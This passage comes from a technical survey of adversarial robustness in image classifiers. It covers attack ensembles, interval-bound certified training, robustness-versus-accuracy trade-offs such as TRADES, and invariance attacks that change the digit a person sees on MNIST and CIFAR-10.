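The attack sets were tested on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that had not been used to choose the attacks. For ℓ2, a set limited to 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For ℓ1, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The best result for ℓ∞ was 10 of 13. Changing the budget also moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ℓ2 ranking.

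Scionis and colleagues did not test MNIST, where thresholds may be a particular problem for this method. Minimum-distance attacks usually follow gradients, so a set of them could all fail in the same flat region. A tester who uses such a set on MNIST should add the Boundary Attack or another attack that starts far from the original image.

### Language-model agents as testers

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, and language-model agents may be able to do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark introduced in a 2025 preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, measures how well they do it. An agent receives the paper and code for an image defence and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from published research and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises.

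In the conference version of the paper, presented later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research defences. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty came from working with untidy research code. Out of 211 papers with suitable code, even the researchers themselves could get the defences from only 46 running after a few hours of work on each.

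These figures are probably out of date. The public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Agents built on current models would probably break more of the defences. An agent's success is useful to a developer because anyone can check the images it produces. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a defence, because the 2025 agents failed against most of the research defences.

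### Proving a bound instead of trying attacks

In certified training, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, the developer lowers a calculated upper limit on the loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual method, interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and can vary by $r$ in either direction, its outputs have

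$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and constants, and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A unit that sets negative values to zero does the same to both ends of its range.

The resulting limit is safe but can be too pessimistic. Suppose two pixels have values $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the budget is 0.1, and the network has two hidden units:

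$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{lead} = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.1.$$

The correct label leads by 0.5 on the unaltered image. Across all allowed changes, $h_1$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and $h_2$ from 0 to 0.4. IBP combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$ and gives a minimum lead of 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1, so it cannot rule out an error. But that combination would require $x_1$ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at the same time. The true minimum is 0.1, at $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, so no allowed change makes the label wrong.

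The worst-case loss for an image therefore lies between two values that the developer can compute:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \;\leq\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) \;\leq\; L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while plain interval bound propagation (IBP) training reduces an upper bound. Many recent methods train on a weighted mixture of the two, because training on the upper bound alone restricts the network too much.

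After training, a slower program called a verifier tries to prove that each image keeps its correct label. It uses tighter limits than IBP. If these are not enough, it splits the problem into cases, such as a hidden unit being on or off. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds within a time limit.

### The best certified results on MNIST

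Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network with PGD, then train a student of the same seven-layer design. The student learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while an IBP term keeps it provable:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

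KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and α sets the weight of the IBP term. The table compares these networks with Kaulen and colleagues' best one at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, PGD-trained teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| Melis and colleagues, student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
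| Kaulen and colleagues, tuned IBP | 98.52% | Not reported | 94.00% |

The student's true robust accuracy must lie between 93.98% and 94.64%, a range of 0.66 points. For the teacher, attacks give an upper bound of 93.83%, but the verified lower bound is about 0%. That estimate is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures would not be very surprising even if a fifth of all images were provable.

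Both certified figures are about 6 points above the 88.00% upper limit for the challenge network. Certified training does not explain the whole gap, because the PGD-trained teacher also scored far above 88% with the larger seven-layer design. The two certified figures are effectively equal, since Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below half a point as within the variation between training runs. They tuned several methods, found similar results for all of them on MNIST, and concluded that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit at this budget.

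Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested two verifiers on four networks, using 300 MNIST images and a perturbation budget of 0.2. One verifier certified two to five more images per network than the other. That left three to eight images per network for which that verifier could not prove robustness and PGD found no adversarial example.

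### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers one perturbation type and one budget around a particular image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says that high ℓ∞ certified accuracy generally guarantees nothing about other perturbation types or about images that differ strongly from the training data. It also says that verifiers which split the problem into cases are too slow to check each new image in a real-time system. Certified accuracy on the test set therefore does not show whether the classifier is robust on a particular new digit.

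The proof also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even where a change makes a person read a different digit. Rounding errors can break this guarantee, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while networks usually run with numbers of about seven significant digits. If the proved lead is extremely small, rounding could reverse it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding by certifying networks as they actually run, including networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

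A robustness theorem certifies a trained network only if the network is shown to meet the theorem's assumptions. Khan and colleagues prove that if the first part of a network stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, and the classifier after it tolerates changes of up to $r$, then the whole network tolerates changes of up to $r/L$. For example, $r = 1.5$ and $L = 3$ would guarantee robustness to changes of up to 0.5. But they enforce the limit on stretching only by penalising violations at randomly sampled points near the training images. Random changes rarely point in the most damaging direction, so the true maximum stretching can be much greater than the samples suggest. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their network's robustness as "empirical rather than certified". On MNIST, its accuracy was 52.9% under PGD with a budget of 0.2.

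## Weighing robustness against clean accuracy

Adversarial training often reduces a network's accuracy on ordinary images, although Kwon and Lee's networks lost only about half a percentage point. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends mainly on how often attacks occur and how serious each kind of error is.

### The break-even point

Suppose an undefended MNIST network labels 99.4% of clean images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. A defended network scores 97.2% and 52.4%, as the worst-type network did in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. If attackers alter a share $q$ of all inputs, the overall accuracies are

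$$\text{undefended} = 0.994\,(1-q), \qquad \text{defended} = 0.972\,(1-q) + 0.524\,q.$$

The defended network gets more images right when its gain on attacked images exceeds its loss on clean ones:

$$0.524\,q > 0.022\,(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{0.022}{0.022 + 0.524} \approx 4.0\%.$$

If attackers alter 1% of 10,000 inputs, the undefended network labels about 9,841 correctly and the defended one 9,675. If they alter 10%, the figures are 8,946 and 9,272.

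This calculation weights all errors equally. If an error on an attacked image counts $k$ times as much as an error on a clean one, the break-even share becomes $0.022 / (0.022 + 0.524k)$.

| Cost of an error on an attacked image, relative to a clean one | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 30% |
| Equal | 4.0% |
| 10 times | 0.42% |
| 100 times | 0.042% |

A system that reads amounts on cheques might belong near the bottom of the table, because an attacker would choose the misreadings that pay the most, while one that sorts old photographs for a private archive might belong near the top.

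The result also depends on the gap between the two networks' robust accuracies. If a stronger attack lowered the defended network's accuracy to 30%, the break-even share would rise to 6.8% with all errors weighted equally. It would also rise to 6.8% if attackers had only a weaker method that left the undefended network at 22.4% and the defended one at 52.4%.

Counting images can overstate the benefit of the defense if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. An attack on the defended network succeeds 47.6% of the time, so if attempts on different images succeed independently, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success.

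### Clean images, budget and perturbation types

Keeping clean images in the training set can often recover most of the lost clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) trained MNIST networks with PGD, using either adversarial images alone or batches that were half clean. They tested each network at the perturbation budget used to train it. Their undefended network had 99.31% clean accuracy.

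| Budget | Half clean: clean accuracy | Half clean: robust accuracy | All adversarial: clean accuracy | All adversarial: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.1 | 99.43% | 95.29% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| ℓ∞ 0.2 | 99.22% | 90.79% | 98.99% | 92.86% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 99.17% | 89.51% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| ℓ2 1.5 | 99.29% | 87.71% | 99.24% | 88.59% |
| ℓ2 2.5 | 99.12% | 60.27% | 97.79% | 63.73% |

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, both defended networks were slightly more accurate on clean digits than the undefended one. At 0.3, removing the clean images from training lowered clean accuracy by 1.80 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.41 points. By the break-even formula, that tradeoff is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 81% of inputs. At 0.2, the break-even share was only 10%. The half-clean network trained at 0.3 is more accurate overall than the undefended one once attackers alter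 more than about 0.16% of inputs.

Training on more clean images does not always reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu doubled the sampling weight of clean images in their training mixture. In a smaller network, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and adversarial accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose by 1.4. In a larger network, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but adversarial accuracy at the same budget fell by 1.6.

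Whether training on more perturbation types is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on the attacker. In the MNIST experiments of Maini and colleagues, replacing ℓ∞ training with MSD lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 98.3% but raised union accuracy from 3.7% to 58.4%. If the attacker uses all three perturbation types, MSD gives higher overall accuracy once attacks exceed about 1.4% of inputs. MSD is less accurate at any attack rate if the attacker is limited to ℓ∞ changes, because accuracy under those changes also fell, from 90.3% to 62.7%.

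Training on more perturbation types does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training with the average rule over three types gave 84.6% clean accuracy, compared with 83.3% for ℓ∞ training alone and 81.1% for MSD.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the choice into a single number in the training loss. They divide a network's errors under attack into two parts:

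$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural errors are images that the network mislabels without an attack. Boundary errors are correctly labeled images that lie close enough to a class boundary for an attacker to push them across. If a network mislabels 10 of 1,000 clean images and an attacker can make it mislabel another 50, the robust error, which counts both, is 6%.

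Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term compares the output for the clean image with the correct label. The second compares the outputs for the clean and attacked images and, unlike the PGD training loss, doesn't use the label at all.

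The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much clean accuracy the network may give up to make its output steadier. Suppose there are two classes and training can move the network to either of two states. With cross-entropy as the loss, the totals are:

| | Probability of correct label, clean | Probability of correct label, attacked | Total loss, 1/λ = 1 | Total loss, 1/λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.247 | 1.432 |
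| State B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.267 | 1.343 |

A weight of 1 favours state A, which is better on clean images, and a weight of 6 favours state B, which changes less under attack.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with inputs on a line, where the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can move any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. Training approaches the first classifier as $1/\lambda$ shrinks to zero and the second as $1/\lambda$ grows without limit.

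TRADES requires little change to the code of the PGD training loop. The attack maximises the second term instead of the usual loss. It has to start from a small random perturbation, because at the original image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

Varying the weight had very different effects on MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10, at 0.031.

| 1/λ | MNIST clean | MNIST under PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD |
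|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing the weight from its smallest to its largest value lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point on MNIST and by almost ten points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a weight of 2 was enough to achieve most of the robustness, with a robust accuracy of 95.45%.

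At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, with a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 99.48% clean accuracy. An undefended network of the same design reached 99.50%, or about two fewer errors in 10,000 digits. TRADES accuracy was 96.07% under 40 steps of PGD and 95.60% under 1,000. PGD training on the same design gave 99.36% clean accuracy and 96.01% under 40 steps, so TRADES had little advantage over it on MNIST.

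The best weight on robustness depends on the size of the network. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020, a different team from DVERGE's) reports results for two MNIST networks trained with TRADES at a budget of 0.1. In the smaller network, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 99.26% to 97.54%, and accuracy under PGD, from 96.60% to 93.68%. In the larger one, clean accuracy stayed at about 99.6% and accuracy under PGD rose from 98.10% to 98.73%. The apparent trade-off may therefore be due to limited network capacity.

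### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some tasks force a choice. Their task is the one that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features, which are jointly very accurate, but not the strong one, which is right with probability $p$. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

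If the strong feature is right on 95% of clean examples ($p = 0.95$), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. To reach 99%, the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong. An attacker can create the same conflict between features in the other 95%. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, so it is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%. More training data would not raise this limit, because the conflict is part of the task.

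Yang and colleagues argue that real images are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every MNIST training image to the nearest one with a different label, and the smallest was 0.737. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, which is also several times the usual budget. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can label each image by the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\; \text{dist}(x,\, \text{class } i).$$

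An image that moves by less than $r$ stays within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label cannot change. On MNIST, $r$ is about 0.37, which is more than the usual perturbation budget of 0.3. The task in Tsipras and colleagues' proof has no such gap between classes, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features overlap.

A developer may be unable to train such a classifier even though one exists, because the distance rule requires knowing every image in each class and a developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection with a family of artificial tasks. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, and an algorithm can learn a classifier with perfect clean accuracy from examples, but there may be no algorithm that can learn the robust one.

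Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that imperfect training explains part of the loss in clean accuracy. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, so the researchers tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Because both improved, the original network could not have been at a fundamental limit on the trade-off between them. A network given ordinary training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%.

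The newest theory suggests that the trade-off is limited. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two classes and a classifier that can take any shape. They prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary if the latter is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. The two classifiers can disagree only on images between the boundaries, so the loss in clean accuracy is small when few images lie there.

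Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two papers' results do not conflict, because Morris and colleagues assume smoothly varying data, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' task takes only two values. The newer guarantee is far from practical for MNIST. In the smooth case, its constant typically grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The version for finite data needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples for $d$ pixels, which is more than $10^{600}$ for 784 pixels and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

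Robust models still lose clean accuracy on colour photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with small ℓ2 changes, to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the matches were approximate, but average losses were still 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact matches were counted.

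These losses greatly raise the break-even point, the share of inputs that must be attacked for a robust model to match an undefended one in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the average robust model lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy and kept 53.4% accuracy under attack. If the undefended model's accuracy drops to zero under attack, the break-even point is about 12% of inputs.

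No result here shows that a trade-off is unavoidable on MNIST, and with TRADES the loss in clean accuracy was only two additional errors per 10,000 images. The dataset probably helps because its classes are far apart, broad strokes are enough to identify most digits, and a network can block most ℓ∞ changes by thresholding the pixels. Adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this effect most clearly on MNIST, and it faded as they added training images. The loss of clean accuracy becomes noticeable when the network is small, when training at a large perturbation budget includes no clean images, or when the defence must cover perturbation types that thresholding does not block.

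### Digits that change while the label stays

A robust network with high clean accuracy may still ignore changes that turn one digit into another. In the extreme case, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* points out, a classifier that gives every image the same label resists every attack but cannot tell digits apart. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how insensitive robust MNIST networks are to such changes. Their attack reverses the usual aim by trying to change the digit a person sees without changing the network's label.

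The attack does not use any network that it will later test:

1. Take a test digit and collect training images with other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, and choose the version closest to the test digit.
3. For an ℓ∞ attack, move each pixel of the test digit towards the chosen image by at most 0.3 or 0.4.
4. For an ℓ0 attack, group the pixels that differ substantially into clusters, and copy only the clusters needed to make the new digit. A generative model judges which combination looks most like that digit.

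Tramèr and colleagues made 100 altered digits of each kind and edited another 50 test digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of people gave the image the same new label. None of the unaltered images met that standard, and people labelled 98 of 100 unanimously.

The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded and, in the other columns, how often each network agreed with people on images where most people's choice had changed. The last network is the rounded version of Schott and colleagues' analysis-by-synthesis model.

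| Change | People saw a new digit | Undefended network agreed | PGD-trained network (ℓ∞ 0.3) agreed | Rounded analysis by synthesis agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The exact gaps are uncertain because the sets of successful images are small and the networks differ in design. However, when Tramèr and colleagues trained one design with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4, the network agreed with people less as the budget grew. This insensitivity extends beyond the training budget, whereas robustness to ordinary attacks stops near it. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one did on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

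A certified network from another group provably labeled 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. Hand editing was more effective, changing the label people gave to 88% of digits at the same budget. The network agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images.

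A budget of 0.4 is large enough to make one digit look like another because it can remove most of the contrast between ink and background. An attacker can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. With a budget of 0.3, the strokes would be at 0.7 and 0.3, so the old digit usually remains clearer. Once the budget lets an attacker change a 3 into a legible 5, adversarial training trains the network to classify that 5 as a 3.

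A smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel distance does not match how different two images look to people. Changing a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another, while a much larger change spread over the background may leave the original digit obvious. If the budget is small enough to exclude every change that creates a new digit, larger changes that don't affect how a person reads the digit may still fool the network.

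These results also limit how high robust accuracy should go. People saw a different digit within the 0.3 box for 21% of the sampled images (give or take about 4 points), so a classifier that always agreed with people could have at most about 79% robust accuracy at that budget. The best certified networks keep the original label throughout the box on 94% of test digits. If the sample is representative, then for at least 15% of digits, the box contains an image that those networks label differently than people do.

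This is consistent with the distance of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because they compared only images in the dataset, which does not include the altered digits. The nearest-class rule would also give many of the altered digits their old label, so it guarantees robust accuracy as researchers usually measure it, but not agreement with the labels people would give.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem, for the same reason. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so neither the training set nor the test set contains many of these intermediate shapes. A network can therefore rely on features that are too robust. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict an 8 on MNIST and remains predictive under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

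Ordinary robustness tests can even give higher scores to networks with this fault. Raising the training budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased accuracy under PGD at 0.4 from 7% to 90%, measured against the original labels. Tramèr and colleagues partly corrected the problem by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training, which made it harder for a network to resist very large changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.
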